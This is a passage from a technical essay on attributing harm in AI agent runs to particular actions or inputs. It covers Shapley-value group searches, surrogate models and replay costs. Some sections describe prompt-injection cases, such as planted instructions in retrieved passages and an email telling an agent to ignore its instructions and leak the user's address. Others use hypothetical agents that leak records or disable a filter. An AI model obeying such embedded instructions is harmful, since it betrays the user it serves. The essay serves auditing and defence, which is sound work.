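| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Each passage removed in turn | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

The group search is as accurate as using 20 orders over single passages and takes about a fifth of the time. But testing each passage alone takes only four seconds and is just as accurate, because each planted instruction is enough to cause the wrong answer. The search is more useful when a wrong answer depends on several texts together. Wang and colleagues also planted pairs of texts that cause a wrong answer only in combination, such as an instruction to give Bob's favourite phrase and a separate text containing that phrase. TracLLM found 95% of these texts in one type of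 attack and 91% in another, compared with 14% and 36% when testing each passage alone.

TracLLM runs the search three times, scoring groups by their Shapley values, by testing each alone and by removing each in turn, and gives each text its highest score from the three searches. For the Shapley estimate, it averages only the top 20% of a group's contributions, on the grounds that most orders reveal little about a group. That works for probabilities computed without random sampling, but would be a mistake if each outcome came from a single sampled continuation. If the outcome is harmful half the time whatever the agent does, a harmless group still appears to cause harm in about five of 20 orders. Its top four contributions would then usually all be 1, giving it the highest possible score.

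### The search on 2,000 actions

Halving 2,000 actions down to single actions takes 11 levels. With $K=5$, the search starts scoring at the third level, with eight groups of 250 actions, then scores up to ten groups at each of the next eight levels. Scoring a level with one random order takes one more evaluation than there are groups, so the whole search takes up to $9+8\times 11=97$ evaluations.

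| Groups kept per level | Evaluations with one order per level | With 20 orders per level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 | 1,940 |
| 10 | 164 | 3,280 |
| 20 | 279 | 5,580 |
| 40 | 470 | 9,400 |

In the noise-free storage run, 20 orders per level with $K=5$ would give all three causes credit at every level with about 99% probability. Random orders over single actions need about 30,000 evaluations to achieve the same. Noise also matters less. If incomplete coalitions leak 1% of the time, only one or two chance leaks occur in the 20 orders at each level, while each real cause receives credit in about seven of those orders.

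The 1,940 evaluations execute about 3.9 million actions, roughly an eighth of what 16 replays from every action require. On text, TracLLM also runs faster in later rounds because it leaves discarded passages out of the prompt. Agent runs may not get the same speedup, because the agent may still work through the whole job after harmless defaults replace the discarded actions.

Harm is harder to trace when it requires many actions together. If the leak needed 40 actions, only the last one added in each order would get credit, so 20 orders could identify at most 20 of the groups involved. It would take about 330 orders at each level, or 150,000 evaluations in total, to be 99% sure of crediting every group at a given level. But removing one group at a time would find all 40 actions in 470 evaluations, because removing any needed group prevents the leak. This is a good reason to combine several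 scores, as TracLLM does, instead of relying only on Shapley values.

An auditor can check each round by replaying the run with only the surviving groups. If the harm no longer occurs, the search has discarded something necessary. The check requires evaluating one coalition per level, with several continuations if the outcome is noisy.

### From steps to sentences

The two-level method that Qian and colleagues use to explain a single action, first by pieces of history and then by sentences, needs no new continuations. The first level gives each piece this score:

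$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

Here $a$ is the action and $C_i$ is the $i$-th piece of history. To explain the copy command at action 1,940 of the storage run, the first level would compute one probability for each of the 3,879 earlier actions and observations.

The gain $g_i$ is a piece's contribution in only one order, the chronological one. If two emails each contain the same malicious instruction, the first gets nearly all the credit. If two messages work only together, the later one gets the credit. The method can therefore pass over a relevant piece at the first level and never analyze its sentences.

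Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had built themselves, with Llama 3.1 70B as the agent. In one, the agent opened an email that told it to ignore its instructions and send the user's address to an outsider. The email had the largest gain, and the injected command was its highest-scoring sentence. Five people independently marked the sentences they thought were responsible in each run, and the answer key included only sentences that all five marked. The method's top sentence was in the key 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting sentences one at a time.

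These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be due to chance. They also cover only sentences in pieces the first level already selected, so they show that the second level agrees with human readers, but not how often the first level discards the real source.

### Causes that a group search loses

A group that contains an important action can still score zero if a harmful action and a protective one in the group cancel out. In the filter example, suppose that turning the filter on and turning it off are in one group and the transfer of customer records is in another. The transfer leaks the records with or without the filter group, and the filter group alone leaks nothing, so the filter group scores zero and the search discards it.

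Yet if the agent had not turned the filter off, the filter would have blocked the transfer. Inside the group, the Owen values are +¼ for turning the filter off and −¼ for turning it on. These values are easy to see once the group is opened, but the search chooses which groups to open by their totals, and this group's total is zero.

Li, Lee and colleagues identify this danger in their own group search in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026). Their proof requires all the causes to push the outcome in the same direction. When they don't, the paper suggests running a second search on the absolute size of each change in outcome, and keeping any group that either search keeps. This can help when a group raises the outcome in some coalitions and lowers it in others. It doesn't help with the filter group, because keeping or dropping that whole group never changes the outcome.

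Putting the two filter actions in different groups helps. If the auditor randomly assigns the 2,000 actions to ten groups, any two actions land in different groups about 90% of the time, so several random groupings would reveal most cancellations. For safeguards, it is simpler to list every action that changed a permission, filter or alarm and test each one individually.

A cause can also be spread over two groups. If the two actions in the password example are in different groups, removing one group changes nothing, so the auditor has to remove both together. If the two actions start in the same group, a search that removes one group at a time keeps that group until the actions are split into separate groups, then discards both. TracLLM's tests contain five duplicate causes, which explains why removing single passages found only 13% of them.

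When causes are instead necessary together, keeping either group alone produces no harm, so the auditor has to keep both. Shapley values cover both cases because they average over combinations of groups. Another option is to remove each pair of groups in turn. With $K=5$, that takes 388 extra evaluations over the whole search, compared with 1,999,000 for all pairs of single actions.

Grouping can also let one cause hide another. Suppose an agent saves customer records in a shared folder (A), makes the folder public (B) and emails the records to an outsider (C). A and B together leak the records, and so does C alone. If B and C are in one group, that group leaks the records with or without A, so A's group scores zero even though A's ordinary Shapley value is 1/6.

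Wang and colleagues address this kind of failure by removing the causes the search has found, checking whether the outcome still occurs, and searching again if it does. With ten planted instructions and $K=5$, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages. Removing them cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. In the folder example, the records would still leak after the auditor removed the email, so a second search would find A and B. The method would miss the filter, because removing the transfer ends the leak and the search stops.

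### A search over a million steps

The longest group searches address a different problem. Li, Lee and colleagues study policies that perform well in a simulator but worse in the real environment, and ask which differences between the simulator and the environment caused the loss. The players are time steps, and a coalition determines the steps at which the simulator's behaviour replaces the real environment's. Their method therefore attributes the loss to errors in the simulator, while the agent's policy stays the same.

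The search starts by splitting the run in half and estimating a Shapley value for each half. It discards any block whose value divided by its length is below a threshold, halves the others and repeats. In one test, an agent playing the video game Pong scored 15 points instead of 21 because its screen occasionally went black. The search found the only two blackouts that mattered, at steps 536 and 1,311 of a run of about 1,860 steps.

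The group search needed 28 to 156 replays across five run lengths between 100 and 3,000 steps. A version without groups needed about 750 replays for 100 steps and 4,200 for 300, and it failed on most or all attempts at 500 steps or more. The comparison somewhat favours the group search, because Li, Lee and colleagues used its results to determine how many blackouts mattered in each run. They did confirm that removing those blackouts restored the score.

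In another test, the search found up to five penalties in a run of a million steps. That run was unusually easy to analyse because a fixed script chose every action, nothing was random, and each penalty subtracted 0.1 from the score whatever happened elsewhere. With purely additive effects like these, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, and leave-one-out effects are exact.

The theorem behind the search shows how much more difficult an agent's run would be. Let $s$ be the smallest value that any cause has, $e$ the estimation error for a block, and $g$ the largest gap between a block's value and the sum of its members' values. For $T$ steps and blocks that split into $B$ parts, the threshold must satisfy

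$$e+g<\text{threshold}<\frac{(s-e-g)\,B}{T}$$

The storage run has $s=1/3$, $T=2{,}000$ and $B=2$, so the guarantee applies only if $e+g$ is below about 0.00033. But the gap $g$ is at least 1/6, because each half of the log has a value of ½ while its members' values sum to 1/3 or 2/3. The guarantee therefore does not apply, although the search would still find the causes if there were no noise.

With noise, the experiments' threshold of $10^{-10}$ would discard almost nothing, since a harmless block rarely has an estimated value of exactly zero. Keeping a fixed number of groups, as TracLLM does, avoids this, but the auditor must then guess the number of causes. The number of replays also grows with the number of causes. Li and colleagues put it on the order of $2^K\log_B T$ for $K$ causes, which is small for three causes but far too large for 40 unless the method goes back to sampling.

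### Subtasks or equal blocks

With equal blocks, the auditor doesn't have to judge where one subtask ends and the next begins, and knows the number of levels in advance. But a block boundary can separate the action that creates a file from the one that copies it, so the replay may keep the copy command without the file. Grouping by subtask keeps more of these dependencies together, which makes the counterfactuals more realistic. An operator could also have left out a subtask in practice, but would have no reason to exclude an arbitrary range such as actions 1,001 to 1,250.

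TracLLM's tests on text give indirect evidence that boundaries matter. When Wang and colleagues split documents into paragraphs, recall was 99%, compared with 70% for 100-word passages and 54% for sentences. Precision and recall together imply that the planted instructions fell into about three paragraphs, six passages or seven sentences. Since the method reports only five texts, it could not find every passage or sentence that contained them. Precision was lowest for paragraphs, at 57%, because only about three of the five reported texts could contain planted instructions.

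Grouping by subtask also has a disadvantage in a safety audit, because agents often make a change and reverse it within the same subtask. This makes the filter problem more likely than with random groups. Subtasks can also vary greatly in length, and searching inside one that contains half the run saves little work. A reasonable compromise is to search by subtask first, then repeat the first few levels with a different grouping to see whether new groups stand out.

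### What time order saves

An action cannot affect anything that happened before it, so two replays can share everything up to the first group on which they differ. Suppose the auditor evaluates all 1,024 coalitions of ten consecutive groups and saves a snapshot whenever a group ends. The first group must be run in two versions, kept and dropped, the second in four, and so on up to 1,024 for the last. That makes 2,046 group executions, 80% fewer than the 10,240 required without sharing.

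If an agent happens to make an unusual choice early on, hundreds of coalitions share it. The auditor therefore has to repeat the whole procedure to measure the uncertainty, as with stored coalition values.

Li and colleagues, in their earlier work on credit assignment, also save work by reusing the recorded result wherever a replay repeats a recorded action in its recorded state. They estimate all the Shapley values from the same replays:

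$$\hat\phi_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\kappa_t(z_m)}{Q(z_m)}\,\bigl(Y-Y^{z_m}\bigr)$$

Here $z_m$ records which actions the $m$-th replay replaced, $Q$ is the probability of sampling that set, $Y$ is the original outcome and $Y^{z_m}$ is the outcome of that replay. The weight $\kappa_t$ is positive if the replay replaced action $t$ and negative if it did not. One replay updates every action's estimate, so $M$ replays of a run with $T$ actions take time proportional to $TM$. Li and colleagues therefore describe the method as linear in the length of the run.

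Regression methods achieve the same saving, and the sampling probabilities that Li and colleagues derive are essentially the geometric mean of those in KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. For outcomes of 0 or 1, these probabilities imply a standard error of at most about $\pi/\sqrt{M}$ per action with $M$ replays, however long the run is. A standard error of 0.05 therefore takes at most about 4,000 replays, and one of 0.01 takes about 100,000. Replaying a run of 2,000 actions is still slow, and 4,000 replays execute about 8 million actions.

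The estimator assumes that the outcome has a finite second moment, which is always true of a score between 0 and 1, and that random events at different states are independent. A service outage can break the independence assumption if it is not part of the recorded state. For example, if the storage service was down during actions 500 to 510, all those actions failed for the same reason, but a replay that reaches a slightly different state would draw a new result, and the service might be working.

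Li and colleagues tested the method on tasks of up to 100 steps. In one task, the agent succeeded only if every step of a chain was correct, and performance fell on longer chains because almost every random set of replacements broke the chain. For a 13-step task in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door, they computed the attributions from 4,096 coalition samples, half the number of possible coalitions.

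### Dropping actions by what depends on them

An action that could not have affected the outcome has a Shapley value of zero, so the auditor can leave it out. One way to find such actions is to record what each action reads and writes, then trace the links backwards from the harm. In the storage run, the trace would start from the exposed records and lead to the copy, the transfer plan and the folder. If the outcome is defined as when outsiders could first read the records, the 60 actions after the copy can also be left out.

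It is hard to tell which actions an auditor can safely drop, because a language model reads its message history before every choice. A file listing may write nothing, but its output could contain the text that led the agent to open the folder. A graph of files and permissions would omit that link, but adding the message history would connect nearly every action to every later one. The auditor can drop actions more safely in a team of agents with separate histories, because they can influence each other only through messages or shared files that the log records.

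DAG-Shapley, the attribution method in the HiveMind system for teams of agents, skips coalitions that the workflow rules out and reuses the agents' intermediate outputs. Suppose three analysts each send a report to a trader, who makes the final decision. Evaluating all 16 coalitions separately takes 32 agent calls. The eight coalitions without the trader produce no decision, and neither does the trader alone, so these nine don't need to be run. The analysts don't depend on each other, so one report from each can be reused across the other seven coalitions. That leaves three analyst calls and seven trader calls, 69% fewer than before.

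*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) examines dependence within the calculation behind a single decision. Its algorithm, MeanRESP, explains agents that plan with an explicit model of states, rewards and the probable results of actions. It represents the calculation of the best plan as a causal model, then looks for the variables whose current values caused the agent's choice. These variables can represent features of the situation, rewards or expected results. The algorithm works with several definitions of cause and responsibility, and has approximate versions for problems too large for exact analysis.

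Nashed and colleagues object that Shapley-based methods score variables individually and miss the effect of changing several at once. They are partly right, because a Shapley value averages joint effects into one number. In a user study, people preferred MeanRESP's explanations to those of existing heuristic methods, which shows that people found the explanations more helpful but doesn't show that the explanations were more faithful. MeanRESP is hard to apply fully to a language-model agent, because the agent's rewards and predictions are not available as separate variables.

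Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use dependence to avoid replays altogether. A language model reads the record of one run and traces each statement that determines the final score back to the earlier statements it came from. This produces a logical rule for each scored statement. For example, if agent B found the evidence and agent E turned it into the answer, the rule is "B and E", and each gets half the credit. If a second route runs from B through C to E, the method removes it as redundant, so C gets no credit. The rules give a value for every coalition, and the Shapley values are calculated from those values.

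Jiang and colleagues prove that the results equal ordinary Shapley values if the record includes every relevant dependency, no agent's work masks another's and the order of the work doesn't matter. They tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents that worked separately, a set-up chosen to satisfy those conditions. It needed 85.7% fewer model calls than evaluating all seven non-empty coalitions. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for having a language model divide the credit directly. Some errors occurred because the method missed one of two parallel routes to the same result, the pattern in the password example.

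The rules combine agents only with "and" and "or", so they cannot represent an action that prevents harm, such as turning on the filter. They also follow the content of statements, but an agent can matter for other reasons. In more complex teams, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but could make the whole system fail if someone corrupted their output. Ranking by this method would put such agents near the bottom.

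## Surrogate models fitted to a run

The logical rules of Jiang and colleagues give an outcome for every coalition, but a language model writes them from the record and nobody tests them. An auditor can instead fit a formula to measured outcomes:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions and measure the outcome of each one by replay.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from a row of ones and zeros, which record the actions that the coalition kept and dropped.
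3. Calculate the attributions from the fitted model.

This surrogate predicts the outcome of any other coalition in a fraction of a second, so the auditor needs no further replays to average over millions of coalitions or to search for a small set of actions whose removal would prevent the harm. KernelSHAP uses an additive model as its surrogate. Other surrogates need fewer evaluations than there are actions, or represent interactions that an additive model cannot.

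### Sparse additive surrogates

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the sentences in a prompt that led a language model to make a particular statement. They delete random sets of sentences, each sentence with probability one half, and after each deletion compute the probability $p$ that the model would produce the same statement. They convert $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because an additive model can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. Then they fit the weights with LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights:

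$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(y_j-b-\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

Here $y_j$ is the measured value for coalition $S_j$, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, about a third of what ordinary regression would need. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure to attribute text to single tokens, again with fewer deletions than sources.

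To check the assumption that few inputs matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and answers drawn from Wikipedia, only a few sentences were relevant, even in long prompts.

In the storage run, if each coalition keeps each action with probability one half, one coalition in eight contains all three causes and leaks. The best additive fit gives each cause a weight of 1/4, the probability that a random coalition contains the other two, and gives every other action zero. With about 300 evaluations, chance correlations would give harmless actions apparent weights of up to about 0.13, so the three causes would stand out. Chance leaks in 1% of the other coalitions would barely change this.

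Before the penalty shrinks them, the weights estimate *Banzhaf values* rather than Shapley values. A Banzhaf value is an action's average effect over all coalitions, counted equally, while a Shapley value is its average effect over all orders. In the storage run, the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4, although the harm to be explained is 1.

If the leak needed 40 actions jointly, only about one coalition in a trillion would contain them all. Every sampled coalition would be harmless, so the fit would give every action zero weight. Drawing the coalition's size uniformly, as Leverage SHAP does, raises the proportion to one in 41, because some coalitions then keep nearly every action. Redundant causes are a problem for the same reason. If ten actions were each enough to cause the leak, only one coalition in 1,024 would lack all ten.

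Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attributions in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in the statement's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well attributions predict the effects of random deletions. For each deletion, it adds up the weights of the remaining sentences, then takes the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities across deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out effects, attention weights and two other methods on three datasets. It also gave the highest score to a planted malicious instruction more than 95% of the time.

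Both measures suit an auditor looking for strong causes. But a rank correlation over random deletions gives little information about a harm that almost never occurs under those deletions.

### Interactions among a thousand inputs

A surrogate with a term for every group of five among 1,000 inputs would need more than 8 trillion terms. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by writing the value function as a Fourier transform over sets:

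$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

The set $T$ adds $F(T)$ to the outcome if the coalition keeps an even number of the members of $T$ and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the deletion example, where files are lost only if the agent takes both actions, all four coefficients have size ¼. In the alarm example, where harm occurs if both actions are kept or neither is, the only nonzero coefficients are $F(\varnothing)=F(\{A,B\})=½$. Both Shapley values are zero in the alarm example, so a Fourier surrogate can reveal an effect that Shapley values do not show.

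SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It evaluates coalitions in structured blocks, and each block yields sums of many coefficients. When large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one of them. SPEX then repeats the block with some inputs switched between kept and dropped, which flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its set $T$. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can decode them despite some noise. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other sums and looks for the next.

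SPEX needs about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ evaluations for $n$ inputs. Kang and colleagues set $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, where $t$ roughly limits the size of the groups that SPEX can identify. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 38,000 evaluations for 1,000 inputs.

One SPEX case study, which resembles an audit, tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

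*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of evaluations by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups that also have large ones. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups obtained by removing one member from a top group were also top groups. Boosted decision trees, which sum many small trees fitted in sequence, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX fits them to randomly chosen coalitions and then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

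The alarm example violates this assumption because the pair has a large coefficient even though neither action has a coefficient of its own. Splitting the sampled coalitions by either action alone leaves the same rate of harm on both sides. Neither split improves the tree's fit, so the fitting procedure will probably miss the pair.

Both papers measure faithfulness as the share of variation in the outcome that the surrogate $\hat v$ predicts:

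$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average outcome over all coalitions. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Kang and colleagues estimate $R^2$ from 10,000 random coalitions for each text, and Butler and colleagues from 1,000. SPEX scored up to about 20% higher than methods that rate each input separately. ProxySPEX scored 15–25% higher than LASSO on inputs with 60 to 512 parts, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth as many evaluations.

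An attribution can be correct and still have a low $R^2$. Butler and colleagues mention that Shapley values can score below zero, as they do in the storage run. For a coalition with two of the three causes, adding up the exact Shapley values predicts an outcome of 2/3, but the actual outcome is 0. Such errors give an $R^2$ of −0.90 over random coalitions, worse than always predicting the average, although the values identify exactly the right actions. Even the best additive model has an $R^2$ of only 0.43.

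Fourier surrogates also work poorly for harms that require many actions. The storage leak has eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8, which SPEX could find, but a leak that needs ten actions has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. The Möbius transform would represent that leak with one term, but Kang and colleagues rejected it because it amplifies noise. Their choice of the Fourier transform therefore suits noisy text models better than rare joint causes.

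### Correcting what the surrogate missed

Attributions read off a surrogate are exact for the surrogate and only approximate for the run. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct the difference with a method they call Regression MSR. Because Shapley values are additive,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

for any surrogate $f$. The first term comes directly from the surrogate. The second is the Shapley value of the surrogate's errors, which the auditor estimates from sampled coalitions. If the size of each coalition is drawn uniformly from 0 to $n$, their general formula becomes

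$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[v(S_j)-f(S_j)\bigr]\,c_i(S_j),\qquad c_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n+1}{|S|} & \text{if } i\in S\\[8pt]-\dfrac{n+1}{n-|S|} & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

If a coalition turns out more harmful than the surrogate predicted, the values of the actions it kept go up and the values of the actions it dropped go down. The variance depends on the surrogate's squared errors rather than the squared outcomes.

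The estimate is unbiased if the surrogate was fitted to different coalitions from those used to correct it. Witter and colleagues do this by *cross-fitting*. They split the sample into parts, use each part to correct a surrogate fitted to the rest, and average the results. Using the same coalitions for fitting and correction makes the surrogate's errors look too small. For a linear surrogate fitted by weighted least squares, this reuse makes the correction exactly zero, so the result is identical to Leverage SHAP.

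In tests on eight datasets, Regression MSR with boosted trees had errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. These gains require many evaluations, because with few the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP was more accurate. The tests used 10 to 640 evaluations per player, which would be 20,000 to 1.28 million for a run of 2,000 actions.

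Decision trees are convenient surrogates because their Shapley values have a simple formula. A coalition reaches a leaf of the tree if it keeps $r$ particular actions and drops $l$ others. If the leaf predicts the value $c$, each of the $r$ actions gets $c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!}$ and each of the $l$ actions gets $-c\,\frac{r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!}$. In the filter example, two leaves predict a leak:

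| Leaf | Transfer | Filter on | Filter off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the transfer, drops turning the filter on | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| Keeps all three actions | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Sum | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The sums are the exact Shapley values, and the calculation visits each leaf only once.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend both the leaf formula and the correction to interactions. Their method, ProxySHAP, replaces $\phi_i$ in the decomposition with the interaction of any group of actions. They measure its accuracy by *relative mean squared error*, the summed squared error divided by the summed squares of the exact interactions, so they can measure it only on games whose exact interactions are known.

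The correction behaves very differently for single actions and for groups. Thies and colleagues prove that with $m$ evaluations its variance is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M^2\log n}{m}\ \text{ for one action,}\qquad \frac{M^2\,n^{k-1}}{m}\ \text{ for a group of } k\ge 2,$$

where $M$ is the surrogate's largest error. For 2,000 actions and 15,000 evaluations, the constants in their proof limit the standard error to 0.033 for one action and 0.52 for a pair, if the surrogate is wrong by up to 1 in every coalition. If it is wrong by 1 in only 1% of coalitions, spread evenly, both figures fall to a tenth. Even then, the correction for a pair could add more error than it removes.

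Their experiments on 32 tabular datasets follow the same pattern. The correction reliably improved Shapley values. It also improved pairwise interactions in small games, but the benefit shrank as the number of players grew, and for larger groups the correction could make the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend correcting interactions mainly when there are fewer than 30 players, or when the number of evaluations far exceeds $n^{k-1}$. They use the same coalitions for fitting and correcting because this worked better in practice, although the theorem does not strictly cover that case.

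ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier interaction methods across most of 54 datasets, none of which is an agent run. On the three largest, which have 1,024, 1,617 and 1,776 players (close to the length of the storage run), it estimated pairwise interactions faster and more accurately than ProxySPEX. But the models explained in those three games were boosted trees, which are unusually easy for a tree surrogate to fit. ProxySHAP also did well when the explained model was not a tree, but those games had at most 90 players.

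### A good fit that misses the harm

Suppose that in a run of 2,000 actions, an agent emails customer records to an outsider and also sets up a scheduled job that copies them to a public website. Setting up the job takes ten separate actions, all necessary. The records leak if a coalition contains the email or all ten of the job's actions.

Consider a surrogate that predicts a leak only when the coalition keeps the email, and always predicts one then. If each action is kept with probability one half, this surrogate is wrong in only one coalition in 2,048, and its $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is 0.998. There is a 61% chance that it is right about all of 1,000 sampled coalitions. But it is wrong about the full run without the email, which is the case that matters to an operator who plans to block such emails. The surrogate predicts that blocking them will prevent the leak, but the leak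 would still happen.

Residual correction makes the values for the email and the ten actions more accurate, but it does not distinguish those ten from many harmless actions. The exact Shapley values are 10/11 for the email and 1/110 for each of the ten actions. If the auditor draws coalition sizes uniformly, about eight of 1,000 coalitions contain the whole job but not the email. Correcting for these eight lowers the email's value from 1 to about 0.91 and raises each of the ten actions to about 0.009, in line with the exact values. But these coalitions keep about 85% of the actions on average, so around 520 harmless actions also appear in all eight and receive the same 0.009.

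Random test coalitions are therefore a poor check on a surrogate in a safety audit. The auditor would find this error by removing the blamed actions and checking whether the harm remains, as in TracLLM. They could then fit a new surrogate using only coalitions that omit the email, so that every leak in the sample comes from the second route.

### Choosing coalitions from earlier results

Most surrogates are fitted to coalitions drawn at random in advance. ShaplEIG instead chooses each coalition after fitting a surrogate to the previous ones. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every coalition. The model treats two coalitions as similar if they differ in few actions, with each action weighted by an amount learned from the outcomes. If switching an action hardly changes the outcome, coalitions that differ only in that action provide almost the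 same information, so evaluating both would be wasteful.

ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. In 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations, Rundel and colleagues found that it had the lowest error, with only brief exceptions. Choosing coalitions only because their outcomes were uncertain often did worse than choosing at random, so ShaplEIG's advantage comes from targeting the uncertainty that affects the attributions.

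The fitting in ShaplEIG takes up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) is 233 to 1,634 times faster. It evaluates complementary coalitions in pairs, models only the part of the value function that affects Shapley values, and refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Across 15 games, its error was 0.53 to 1.48 times that of ShaplEIG, with a geometric mean ratio of 1.03.

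They then compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods, using 256 to 8,192 evaluations on games with 13 to 111 players. Its average rank by error was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, where 1 is best, and the next best method ranked between 2.0 and 2.6. It needed up to about half as many evaluations for the same accuracy. Its extra computation was worthwhile once an evaluation took a tenth of a second, and an agent replay takes far longer than that.

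Between refits, ShapleyOG chooses coalitions based on which ones it has already chosen, not on their outcomes. An auditor could therefore select a whole batch and replay it on many machines at once. This largely avoids waiting for each result before choosing the next coalition, which would be a serious drawback if a replay took days.

The length of a run is a bigger obstacle, because ShapleyOG begins by evaluating every action alone and every coalition that lacks one action. For 2,000 actions, this takes 4,002 evaluations before the method makes any adaptive choices. Rundel and colleagues made the calculations feasible for a game with 1,024 players, but they leave open whether the accuracy advantage persists at that size. Each coalition also had the same outcome every time in the experiments. If the auditor sampled only one continuation per coalition, they would have to estimate the noise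 as well, or the model would represent a chance leak as a fixed property of the coalition.

### From one model call to a long replay

In most of these experiments an evaluation is a single call to a model that classifies a text, an image or a row of a table. For the storage agent, it is a replay of nearly 2,000 actions:

| Method | Evaluations for 2,000 actions | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, three causes | about 300 | 0.6 million |
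| ShapleyOG, starting design only | 4,002 | 6 million |
| SPEX | 42,000 | 84 million |
| ProxySPEX, range tested | 44,000–175,000 | 88–350 million |
| Regression MSR, range tested | 20,000–1.28 million | 40 million–2.6 billion |

By comparison, replaying 16 times from every action executes 32 million actions. The ProxySPEX row follows Butler and colleagues' rule of $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ evaluations, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. Grouping the actions into 100 groups of 20 reduces the lower end of that range to about 1,300 evaluations, or 2.7 million executed actions. The surrogate can still detect interactions between groups, but not causes that cancel out within a group.

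An agent's outcome also contains less information than a probability. ContextCite reads the probability of a statement directly from the model, so one call is enough to detect that a deletion lowered it from 0.99 to 0.90. If the auditor sees only whether harm occurred, detecting the same difference takes roughly 50 continuations with the deletion and 50 without it. The auditor also can't fit a surrogate to the logit of a single outcome, because the logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, but can fit the outcomes directly or use logistic regression, which predicts a probability from zeros and ones.

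Dropping half of an agent's actions is also more disruptive than deleting half the sentences in a prompt. If the copy command in the storage run needed 20 earlier actions to have any effect, it would work in fewer than one in a million coalitions under ContextCite's sampling. Nearly every outcome would be harmless, so the surrogate would have nothing to learn from. Sampling larger coalitions would help. Letting the agent redo missing work would also help, but it has the usual drawbacks of a redraw.

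An obvious way to save replays is to evaluate coalitions with something cheaper, such as a smaller model or simulated tools. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, separate the error that this adds from the error of fitting the surrogate. They want to know how much each contributor of training images affects an image generator. The true value function $v$ requires retraining the generator on the coalition's images. Their cheaper version $\tilde v$ keeps the generator trained on everything and asks it only for the kinds of images that the coalition supplied. They fit boosted trees $f$ to $\tilde v$, and the total error satisfies

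$$\|\phi(f)-\phi(v)\|\ \le\ \|\phi(f-\tilde v)\|+\|\phi(\tilde v-v)\|$$

More evaluations of $\tilde v$ reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. On one dataset, the faster version took 11 minutes per coalition instead of 234. Its typical error was 7% of the range of outcomes, while two retrainings with different random seeds typically differed by 5%. On another dataset, these figures were 27% and 12%.

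Their most favourable accuracy figures cover only the first term, because they come from artificial games with no version that took less compute and could introduce a second error. In these ten-player games, after 512 evaluations, which cover half of all possible coalitions, the trees had an error of 0.010 and KernelSHAP had an error of 0.085.

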